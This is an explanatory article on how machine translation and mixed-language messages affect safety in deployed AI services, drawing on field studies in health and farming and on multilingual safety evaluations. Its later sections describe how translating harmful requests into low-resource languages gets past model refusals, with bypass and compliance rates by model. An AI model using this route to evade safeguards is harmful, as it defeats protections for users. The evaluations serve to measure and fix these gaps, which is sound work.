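# Safety implications of translation layers and code-switching in deployed AI products

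## What are translation layers and code-switching?

A translation layer is a component that machine-translates text between a user and an AI model, or between a user and a safety filter. For example, when someone asks a chatbot a question in Swahili, software may translate the question into English for a model that receives only English, then translate the answer into Swahili. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation, message or sentence, as when a Hindi speaker uses English words in a Hindi question. Many researchers call this code-mixing.

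Translation layers and code-switching are both common in AI products outside the English-speaking world. They affect safety because a safeguard can act only on the text it receives, and developers build many safeguards mainly for English. Translating a message, or mixing languages such as Hindi and English within it, can change whether the model refuses a harmful request, how accurately a filter separates safe messages from unsafe ones, and which moral and political positions the model's answers convey.

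### Why products translate

Models and document collections tend to work best in English, which many of the people who need them do not write. One example comes from the AIEP (Agricultural Information Exchange Platform) Initiative, funded by the Gates Foundation and run by the German development agency GIZ. From late 2023 to early 2025, five groups of organisations in the initiative built AI advisory services for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that most good, current farming advice exists only in English. Most of the groups therefore ran the model in English and used machine translation for its inputs and outputs, although one also built a system that could search Swahili documents directly.

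*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight services in health, farming, education and law, including Shiksha Copilot, which drafts lesson plans for Indian teachers. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote good lessons in English but performed poorly in Kannada, a language of southern India. Sarvam 2B, a model for Indian languages, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons. The developers therefore used GPT-4 to write the lessons and Sarvam 2B to translate them.

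Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or labelled data for training models. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. More than 100 million people speak Swahili (Kiswahili in the language itself), but *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) classifies it as low-resource. Some projects set a numerical threshold. The translation project NLLB-200 counted a language as low-resource if it had fewer than one million publicly available sentence pairs with another language.

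In practice, the label is relative. The AIEP teams found Swahili and Hindi fairly easy to support, while Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar remained hard. The case for translating has also weakened for the bigger languages, because the best models can already translate and reason in a single step for Swahili and Hindi, as Collis and colleagues note.

### Refusal, moderation filters and platform moderation

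A refusal is a model's own reply declining a request. Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two stages of training. First, they give it example requests paired with good replies, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. Then people, or another model following written rules, compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model thus learns a tendency to refuse from examples in particular languages. Researchers measure this tendency with the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal.

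Few organisations that deploy these services train a model themselves. One exception is the team behind PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. The team further trained a language model to cover poorly supported African languages, and included BeaverTails, a public safety dataset with prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. A cheaper method is to write safety rules into the model's instructions. ASHABot, an assistant for Indian community health workers, is instructed to reject questions about the sex of an unborn baby because Indian law forbids revealing it.

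A moderation filter is a separate classifier or model that labels a message or reply as safe or unsafe. The operator decides whether to respond to the label by blocking the message, sending a stock reply, or passing the case to a person. A filter can catch a request that the model would have answered, but only in languages the filter handles well, and commercial filters support a limited set of languages.

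PROMPTS uses a related filter. Its team hand-labelled about 100,000 real messages and trained a small classifier to recognise what a mother wants and how urgent her case is. The classifier's score determines whether the language model or a human helpdesk answers. A developer told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that ready-made classifiers had consistently failed at this because the messages mixed local languages with English so heavily.

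Platform moderation deals with what people publish to one another on services such as Facebook or TikTok. Automated classifiers do part of the work and human moderators do the rest, and in East Africa many of the moderators work for outside contractors in Nairobi. Users are not talking to a model that could refuse a request, and an error means a harmful post stays up or a harmless one comes down. Platforms' moderation experience is still useful for AI products because they were sorting harmful from harmless text in many languages years before chatbots became popular.

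### One question through a farm advisory service

The AIEP services all have two parts, an interface and a reasoning component. The interface includes the channels (telephone, WhatsApp, an app), speech recognition, machine translation and speech synthesis. The reasoning component includes the language model, a collection of farming documents, connections to outside data such as weather forecasts, and software that works out what each question requires.

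Collis and colleagues illustrate the design with a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls because the rains are late. She asks in Swahili, "Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?" (when is the best time to plant my beans?). A speech recognition model transcribes the question, and a translation model translates it into English. The system then classifies the question as being about beans and needing a weather forecast, which it requests from an outside provider. The language model receives the question and the forecast, finds the relevant planting advice in the document collection, and writes an answer in English. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, and a speech model reads it aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

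The AIEP paper lists no moderation filter among its modules. A filter could fit at four points along the route, and the model's own refusal is a fifth safeguard in the middle.

| Where the check sits | Text it reads |
|---|---|
| After speech recognition | The question in Swahili, as the software transcribed it |
| After translation into English | The question in English |
| In the model itself, as a refusal | The English question, the forecast and the planting advice |
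| Before translation back | The answer in English |
| Before speech synthesis | The answer in Swahili |

The Swahili transcript is the closest text to what the farmer said, but checking it requires a filter that works in Swahili. Any English filter can check the translated question, but that text includes any mistakes made in speech recognition and translation. A filter on the English answer can't catch mistakes made when that answer is translated into Swahili, so only a check on the final Swahili text covers the words she will hear.

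Running every check would add delay. A spoken exchange already takes at least four model calls, and all the AIEP teams struggled to keep the delay consistently under five seconds. One group cut its average delay by a factor of 25, but it was still just under ten seconds.

When speed matters less, people can check the output. CataractBot, which answers questions from eye-surgery patients in India, translates before and after it searches its documents. A doctor reviews every message before the patient gets it. FarmerChat, one of the AIEP services, uses a second language model to audit answers against written guidelines.

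### Four arrangements

In a product with a model and a filter, each can receive either the user's words or a translation, which gives four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | The model reads | The filter reads |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | The original | The original |
| Translation for the model only | A translation | The original |
| Translation for the filter only | The original | A translation |
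| Translation for both | A translation | A translation |

PROMPTS works without translation. Its classifier processes the mother's message as she typed it, and its model answers directly in her language. This arrangement is the most demanding for both components, because each has to handle every language that users write in. If the builders of the AIEP pipeline added a Swahili filter right after speech recognition, only the model would receive translated text. If they instead added an English filter one step later, both the filter and the model would receive translated text. An operator whose chatbot handles many languages but whose filter handles only English can translate for the filter alone, so that the chatbot answers the original message while the filter checks an English copy.

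If only the model or only the filter receives a translation, they process different texts. The filter may pass a request because its English translation sounds harmless, even though the model can process the original wording. Translating for both removes that mismatch, but a bad translation then affects both. The same choice applies to replies, and a product may handle them differently from user input.

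### Code-switching, romanisation and script mixing

Strictly speaking, code-switching means changing language between sentences, and code-mixing means blending languages within a clause (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, 2026). Most writers use the terms interchangeably, but the distinction helps when looking at real messages. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual-health chatbot, gives examples of both in English and Urdu. "This task is easy. Main aaj issay khatam karoon gi" switches to Urdu after the first sentence (the second means "I will finish it today"). "Yeh kaam easy hai" ("This task is easy") puts one English word into an Urdu sentence. The Urdu would sound much the same in everyday spoken Hindi.

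Those Urdu words are an example of romanisation, which means writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its usual script. A Hindi speaker might type "aap kaise hain" for "how are you?". *The Invisible Gap* (2026) stresses that such text is entirely Hindi in vocabulary and grammar, and in no sense English. Arabic speakers also romanise, often using digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, as in "saba7 el kheir" for "good morning".

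Hindi typed in Latin letters has no fixed standard for spelling. A user of an Indian maternal health service asked what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy by typing "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which mixes shortened Hindi spellings with an English noun. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites this message as one that a model judged too vague to classify.

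Some mixtures become distinct language varieties, such as Sheng, which developed among young people in Nairobi. It has Swahili sentence structure and many loanwords from English, Hindi and Kenya's other languages, and its vocabulary changes quickly as songs and memes spread. "Niaje, form ni gani leo?" means "Hi, what's the plan today?", with the English word "form" used in a sense it doesn't have in standard English. Models can mistranslate even informal Swahili. In *Beyond Metrics* (2024), translations of one short Kenyan message ranged from "If you are not at school, stay where you are" to "You are not going to school today".

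Script mixing also makes code-switching harder to measure. A message may contain two alphabets, or it may write one language in the script of another, as when a Hindi speaker writes the English word "meeting" in Hindi's Devanagari letters. *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of dialogues in Indian languages, reports a mixing rate of about 20%, but the tool used to measure it looked mainly for Latin letters and so missed English words in Indian scripts.

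That tool performed language identification, which means deciding what language a text is in. A translation layer often relies on this step to choose which translator or filter receives the message. The widely used tool langid.py has no label for Papiamentu, the creole language of Curaçao, so it cannot identify messages in that language. GlotLID covers more than 1,600 languages, but in standard use it does not directly report when a message contains two of them.

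Users seldom say which language they want the answer in. *OLA* (2026) examined 335 chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and users specified this in only 45. Some users blended the languages within a sentence. Others gave the instruction in one language and the material to work on in the other, so no single language label would have fit the whole message.

### How common they are

How often people mix languages depends heavily on where they are writing. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found mixed languages in 40% of a Kenyan sample of comments on popular YouTube channels, 32% of an Indian sample and 30% of a Nigerian one. A language model assigned the labels, and nearly half of the comments came from a search for gender-related keywords, so these are not rates for YouTube as a whole. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource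 languages* (Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues, 2019) reported a lower rate, about 10% of 182,000 questions to a South African health helpdesk for mothers.

Romanisation can be the normal way to write a language. On the Indian maternal health service, Khullar and colleagues found that 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages were in Latin letters. For Kannada, Marathi and Nepali, the native script was more common in their sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) assessed a chatbot's answers to about 14,000 questions in Nepali. The study needed a model that could handle Nepali both in Devanagari, its usual script, and in Latin letters. A product team cannot infer the script from the language alone and has to look at its users' messages.

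People seem to switch languages between messages far more often than within them when they use general chatbots. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life, as they held two short conversations with a chatbot. Depending on the topic and the model, 28% to 67% of the students changed language at least once, but only 1.6% to 3.2% of messages contained two languages. The sample is small, and the chatbot always opened in English, which may have encouraged students to use it. They may also have avoided languages that they expected the chatbot to handle badly. Even so, a product that identifies the language once and keeps that setting for the whole session would have had the wrong setting for many of these students within five minutes.

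## What does a translation step change in a user's message?

A translation step replaces the user's message with a new text, which is often all that the next model or filter receives. Errors in that text can remove a safety signal, such as a drug name, a threat or an urgent symptom. A safety signal is any part of a message that should make a model refuse, a filter raise a flag or a service call in a person. Errors can also create a signal that the user never sent, so that a harmless question looks dangerous and the user gets a refusal.

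These errors are easy to miss because machine translation often reads well even when it is wrong. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who don't know one of the two languages may take fluent wording as a sign of accuracy. An English moderation filter has the same problem, since a mistranslated message can still be a good English sentence.

The best field evidence comes from health and farming services. Their teams recorded wrong answers and unanswered questions but not changes in refusal rates, so claims about how translation affects refusals and filters rest partly on inference.

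### Wrong word senses and names

Translation software must choose among a word's meanings, and specialist vocabulary makes that harder. Hindi speakers may spell the word for paddy (rice in the field) as "dhaan" or "dhan". Collis and colleagues report that translation models from Google and from Bhashini, an Indian government language platform, read some of these spellings as a word for money, so a farmer's question about a crop becomes one about finance.

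Medical terms go wrong in the same way. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of discharge instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle. In one translation, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". In another, a reminder to check the position of a nasal feeding tube became a reminder about a test tube. The study's list of example errors does not show whether the software or a person made each one.

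If a translator replaces a drug's name with an ordinary word, a filter for dangerous drug questions has nothing to detect. Conversely, a literal translation of a harmless idiom like "this heat is killing me" could read as a report of a medical emergency.

Regional words cause trouble even when a system supports the language. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that VetBot, an Indian farming assistant, did not recognise local words for "fever" that farmers in Tamil Nadu used. The developers added the missing words to the model's instructions, but there were too many, and they eventually asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat's better-funded team worked with Bhojpuri speakers to compile a glossary for converting common Bhojpuri words into Hindi before the system processes them.

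### ASHABot in Rajasthan

One of the most detailed accounts of such errors comes from ASHABot, an assistant for Indian community health workers. India has nearly a million of these workers, called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), who start with three to four weeks of training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which an ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi on WhatsApp. The bot searches a collection of government guidelines and training handbooks, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the search finds no answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs.

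Between March and May 2024, the researchers ran a pilot with Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in Rajasthan. Its field workers asked 374 questions and marked 273 of the answers as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The bot answered "I don't know" to the other 75 questions, one in five, mainly because of translation and transcription errors. In one case, the translator turned "ASHA" into "hope", its meaning in Hindi, so the bot searched a collection of health documents for an answer about hope.

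The bot replied "I don't know" 32 times when the team gave GPT-4 the question in the original Hindi, 35 times when they gave it only the English translation, and 32 times when they gave it both.

These counts show very little about which input is best. Ramjee and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, so we can't calculate rates. The gap is also only three questions. Even in the most favourable case, where the Hindi text gained three answers and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The counts also don't show whether the extra answers were correct.

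The team still decided to give the model both versions, since doing so had done no harm in the test and gave the model a second chance to work out what the user meant. This helped once real health workers began using the bot. One ASHA asked aloud about a baby's slow breathing, and the software transcribed "saans" (breath) as "saas" (mother-in-law). The bot replied that the question about a slow mother-in-law probably contained a translation error, then addressed slow breathing in a newborn, which can be an emergency. Ramjee and colleagues credit the paired input for this. The mistake is fairly easy to spot in Hindi because the two words differ by one nasal sound, whereas their English translations look nothing alike.

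The main deployment ran from May to August 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives. The bot answered "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, or 16.4%. In about 93% of those cases, the nurse-midwives did not supply an agreed answer either, so a question the bot couldn't answer because of a language error was unlikely to be answered later.

Even so, "I don't know" is safer than a confident answer to the wrong question, because the user can tell that something went wrong and ask someone else.

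### Speech recognition errors

When users speak, the translator receives the speech recognition software's transcript, including any mistakes. Hindi speakers may pronounce the English word "mushroom" as "mushraum". Collis and colleagues describe a case where the software transcribed this as "machchharon", which the translator correctly rendered as "mosquitoes". A farmer asking about growing mushrooms would get an answer about insects.

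Average accuracy can hide such errors, because one wrong noun may change the whole question. FarmerChat's developers therefore use a score that penalizes mistakes in crop names, pests, diseases, units and numbers more heavily. These terms make up about 20% of the words farmers use with the service.

ASHABot had similar trouble with names. It often misheard Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna", so the team built a small dictionary of corrections. In another question, it transcribed BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC". A nurse-midwife who received the question assumed it was about an unfamiliar vaccine and ignored it. In another message, "vajan" (weight) became "bhajan" (devotional song), but the nurse-midwives listened to the attached recording and answered correctly.

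Voice messages made up 26.7% of the ASHAs' questions but 38.3% of those the bot passed to nurse-midwives. Some ASHAs noticed the mistakes and stopped using voice for critical questions. One preferred to ask a supervisor which vaccine to give, fearing that a misheard question could lead to the wrong injection.

Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. Suppose, using invented figures, that speech recognition keeps a drug name in 95% of the messages that mention one, and translation keeps it in 92% of the transcripts that still contain it. The name then survives both steps in 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, or about 87%, of messages. Out of 1,000 spoken messages that name a drug, about 126 would reach the model without the name, although neither step fails more than 8% of the time. If the system must also identify the language first, and gets it right 97% of the time, the share falls to about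 85%.

The example assumes that the 92% comes from tests on real transcripts. A team that tests its translator on clean written text may get a much higher figure than it would on its users' messages. The AIEP teams had this problem with Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. Digital Green, Karya and Gooey.ai collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained the best Gikuyu speech recognition model available at the time. When they connected it to machine translation, quality was substantially poorer. They had another language model score the results from 0 to 1, where 0 meant nonsense, 0.4 meant that some meaning survived and 1 meant perfect meaning and grammar.

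Collis and colleagues think accent marks may explain the drop. Gikuyu has no standard writing system, and the marks on the letters "i" and "u" vary between transcripts. The translation models' output differed substantially depending on which marks appeared.

### Misidentified, mixed and romanised text

A system that misidentifies the language may send a message to the wrong translator or reject it. CataractBot, the service for Indian eye-surgery patients, asks users to choose a language when they join. The first study of the service, *CataractBot* (2024), covered 343 messages. Three contained an Indian language in Latin letters, which the bot did not support, and it replied that the user seemed to be writing in a language other than the one selected. Yet it correctly answered "agar opration k baad pain ho raha to kya karna" (what to do if there is pain after the operation), a mixture of Hindi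 and English in Latin letters.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a later 24-week deployment that gathered 1,992 messages from 318 patients and companions. Of the questions, 4.46% were in English although the user had chosen an Indian language, 0.41% were in an Indian language typed in Latin letters, and 0.30% were in an Indian language although the user had chosen English. The bot handled 77% of these messages correctly, and it sometimes detected the language problem. When a patient typed a Telugu question about eye drops in Latin letters, with the unit "ml" in it, the bot detected the other language and asked for the question in English. That was safer than guessing, but it left what seems to have been a question about dosage unanswered.

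The bot also replied "I don't know" to 18.64% of questions in Indian languages and 26.74% of spoken questions. Sachdeva and colleagues blame the translation and transcription software, but that can't be the whole explanation. The bot gave the same reply to 23.25% of all practical questions, such as when an operation would take place, often because it had no access to patients' records. The figure for spoken questions is also based on fewer than 100 voice messages.

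Romanisation can weaken a safety signal even without a translator. Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort messages to the Indian maternal health service into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to judge. The four best models put an average of 19.4% of romanised emergencies into the last group, compared with 11.9% of those in native scripts, so a woman who needs urgent care may be asked for more details instead. However, the models were less likely to label a romanised emergency as a non-emergency, so they recognised about the same share of emergencies in both scripts (65.4% romanised, 66.8% native). They also raised more false alarms on romanised messages, treating 7.4% of non-emergencies as emergencies, compared with 3.8% in native scripts.

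Translation can help models sort messages. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the messages before two models sorted them, then scored the results out of 100 with weighted F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

| Text the model received | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanised original | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanised, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
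| Native-script original | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |

Translating romanised messages into English improved the results, but changing only the script improved the results more. For messages already in their native script, translation made the results slightly worse. This fits the idea that translation removes some detail, so it helps only when the original text is even harder for the model to process.

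### Negation, numbers and missing sentences

A translation that drops the word "not" can reverse an instruction or turn a denial into a confession. Current language models seem to preserve negation well in simple text. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the models kept the negation almost every time. Many of the test sentences were short and tidy, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight," so the result is weaker evidence about misspelled messages or noisy recordings, where the "not" may be lost before translation begins.

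Errors still occur in less natural text. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) collects mistakes from translated exam questions. In a Slovenian question about moral judgements, the answer "Not wrong, Wrong" became "Not wrong, not wrong", which made it identical to the next option. A Danish translation changed 200 acres to 200 hectares partway through a legal case, making the land about two and a half times larger. In a French medical question, a boy with breast growth became a female patient, for whom the same symptom would suggest a different diagnosis. A similar error in a user's message could make an overdose look like a normal dose, or the reverse.

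Translators may also leave text out. In an asthma plan that Martos and colleagues checked, one translation kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the next sentence, an instruction to take rescue medicine. If a translator drops the one harmful sentence in a long message, a filter will check only the harmless text that remains.

A language model used as a translator may also explain a text instead of translating it, or refuse to translate it, as *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) documents. The model may obey instructions in the text, and the translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explicitly guards against this risk.

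### Tone, slang and distress

Some warning signs are in how a person says something. Doctors using CataractBot originally received only an English transcript of each voice message, which left out signs of anxiety or impatience and any hint that other people were in the room. *CataractBot* recommends giving doctors access to the recording as well.

Written translation can also weaken a warning. One translation in the Seattle study changed "lethargy", listed as a reason to call a doctor, to "excessive sleeping". The graders were unsure whether this would affect care, but the new wording sounds less serious.

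Translated text often has more unusual wording and a flatter tone than text written directly in the language. Linguists call this translationese. ASHABot's testers complained that its Hindi was "too pure", and they found replies slightly easier to understand after the team replaced Microsoft's Azure translator with GPT-4. If translation has the same effect on a user's message, slang and anger may become neutral, formal English, and a threat could sound like a plain statement. Word-for-word translation could also make a joking insult between friends sound like a real threat.

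Distress is especially hard to translate because people often express it indirectly. A developer told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that metaphors and cultural differences make suicide risk harder to detect across languages. This concern is plausible, but it comes from an interview, and none of these field studies measured how often translation hides a user's distress.

### Error rates in medical translation

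Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how often translation errors could cause harm. Martos and colleagues divided 34 sets of discharge instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. They compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators in four languages. Other professionals graded the translations without knowing which ones were by machine. The table shows the share of sections with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

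| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Machine translation matched the professionals in Spanish but was far worse in Somali. The Chinese translations were poor even though the language has a huge number of speakers, so plenty of training text does not guarantee a good translation.

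Other studies report much higher accuracy for Chinese, partly because they count differently. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences right. But if each sentence has a 90% chance of being right, a section of four sentences has about a 66% chance of being error-free.

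Spoken language adds difficulties. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages from recordings of American doctors, keeping every "um" and hesitation. A researcher read them aloud to Google Translate, which translated them into six languages. Trained interpreters translated the same passages. Clinically significant errors, such as "cyst" for "sciatica", appeared in 33.3% of the app's versions and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. With only 14 passages, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the app and the interpreters is large.

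Newer language models may have narrowed the gap in translation quality between widely used and low-resource languages. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. Each model then translated its own output back into English, and software scored how closely the result matched the meaning of the original. Every model averaged above 0.92 out of 1, with no significant difference between widely used languages and low-resource ones such as Haitian Creole. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the back-translation.

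This is encouraging, but an average similarity score is a poor test of safety because one wrong dose barely changes the score of a long document. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard measures of translation quality, and notes that even advanced systems produce critical errors. Human graders like those in Seattle are more likely to catch these errors.

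All these hospital studies tested translation out of English, the direction a product uses when it returns an answer. A user's message is translated into English, and error rates may differ in that direction. The message is also likely to be shorter, less formal and more often misspelled than a hospital document, which gives the translator less context for correcting a mistake.

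## Do models refuse less outside English, and does translating first help?

Many models refuse fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English, but the gap now varies widely between models. Some leading commercial models show no gap on recent tests, and a few models are less safe in English than in Bengali or Swahili. Whether translating first makes a product safer therefore depends on the model as well as the translator. Few studies directly test translating first, so most of the evidence comes from how models behave in each language.

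In the best-known result, from 2023, GPT-4 complied with about 79% of harmful test requests translated into low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, 2024) counts a request toward the 79% if it worked in any of several languages. Using a single language worked nearly half the time.

### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure covers only the requests that a model answered safely in English, and gives the share of them that drew an unsafe answer after translation:

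bypass rate = (requests answered safely in English but unsafely in translation) ÷ (requests answered safely in English)

Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These rates exclude requests that already got an unsafe answer in English, because translation can't have caused those failures. Including them would make a model that complies with everything look like one whose safeguards fail only in translation.

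However, the bypass rate can only record deterioration. It leaves out requests that a model answers unsafely in English but would refuse in Swahili, so a model that is safer overall in Swahili can still have a high bypass rate. Chance also raises the rate. A model that complied at random with 20% of requests in every language would have a bypass rate of 20%, even though language made no difference.

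Ordinary unsafe-answer rates help show whether models really become less safe outside English. Migone heads research at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data. Its report *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which produced more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 per model per language. Unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected group of models. They rose by less than 6 points in another group, whose models were unsafe in every language, including English. A Welo Data press release (2026) adds that unsafe answers to requests involving hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but increases of that size are hard to explain by chance.

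It is less clear why some languages did worse than others. The riskiest language families were broadly the same across models. In the 2025 account, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in two families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. But commercial software had translated the requests, and Migone found that the riskiest languages also tended to be those where the translations failed. If a translation is garbled, the model never receives the original request, so an odd answer is weak evidence about its safeguards. Migone's finding is an important correction to the 2025 account, which had reported that human review and spot checks kept the meaning intact. The differences between models are more certain, since they remained significant under every control Migone applied.

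Migone also warns against ranking models by bypass rate. Migone calculated the rate with three different ways of applying the English condition, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the answers stayed the same. In a simplified example, model A answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English but answers 27 of those 90 unsafely after translation, a rate of 30%. Model B answers only 50 safely in English and 14 of those unsafely after translation, a rate of 28%, so it looks slightly better. If we count only the 50 requests that both models answered safely in English, which are probably the most blatant ones, model A might answer just 10 unsafely after translation. Its rate would then be 20%, compared with 28% for model B.

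### Models that do worse in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform result in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model run at a particular setting, such as how random its word choice is. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer was safe.

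Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam research, to separate the possible reasons for an unsafe answer. Examiners use it to work out whether a student failed a question because the student was weak or the question was hard. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct.

| Quantity | What it describes | Rough exam equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Model robustness (θ) | How reliably a model answers safely overall | The student's ability |
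| Prompt hardness (β) | How hard a request is to handle safely in English | The difficulty of a question |
| Language difficulty (γ) | How much harder requests are in a given language | Sitting the exam in a second language |
| Prompt-specific gap (τ) | Extra difficulty for one request in one language | One badly translated question |

The probability of a safe answer is σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]). The function σ converts any number to a probability, with zero becoming 50%. δ allows a model to be stronger or weaker in a particular language, and α reflects how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones.

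For example, if a model has a robustness of 2, a request has a hardness of 0.5, and α is 1, the margin in English is 1.5 because the other terms are zero, and the model answers safely 82% of the time. In another language, a language difficulty of 0.3 and a prompt-specific gap of 0.7 would cut the margin to 0.5 and the probability of a safe answer to 62%. But if the model were unusually strong in that language, with a δ of 1.5, the margin would be 2 and the probability 88%, higher than in English.

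That kind of reversal was fairly common, with 22 of the 61 configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Unsafe compliance rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Among the Grok configurations without a reasoning step, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

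Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it had misunderstood the requests. Misunderstanding accounted for about 2.2% of its answers, and after they corrected for this, its rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages. When they repeated the study with another set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, the same number as before. These included fewer Grok configurations and some GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern before. The effect therefore does not seem to be limited to one model family or test set, but which models show it can change with the requests.

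The figure of 22 overstates the number of separate models because Zhang and colleagues ran the same models at up to four randomness settings and counted each setting. DeepSeek's reversal also involves few answers, since it failed on only about 3% of requests overall. The researchers have no explanation for why some models do worse in English.

These results don't really contradict Migone's. The bypass rate leaves out the requests that would reveal a reversal, and most of the ten languages that Zhang and colleagues tested have far more training data than Migone's 78. Both studies show large differences between models. Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often refused a request on one attempt and complied on another. Testing each request only once will therefore miss some unsafe answers that a persistent user may get.

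### Somali, where most answers made no sense

A model can fail to refuse without giving any harmful help, as *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) shows. The study gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, as compliance or as unclear (incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language).

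| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Llama almost stopped refusing requests in Somali, but it complied with only 12, and most of its other answers were useless. Aya refused far less often in Somali but also complied less often. Dahir checked the 30 answers labelled as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages in Somali, all of them from Gemma.

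Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma answered on topic 62% of the time, Aya 22%, Llama 6% and Qwen never. The low refusal rates therefore reflect poor Somali as well as weak safety training. Gemma, the best of the four at Somali, had both the highest refusal rate and the only fluent harmful answers. This suggests that small models will give fewer unclear answers as they learn more Somali, but it doesn't show whether refusals or harmful answers will replace them.

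The study is small, and Dahir alone checked the translations and did the human labelling. All the models also received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, which may have had less effect on their Somali answers. Still, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the same Llama model, with no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 requests in five other languages. That rate is close to the 12% compliance rate in Somali and far below the 93% that would result from counting every non-refusal as a failure.

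### Commercial and open models

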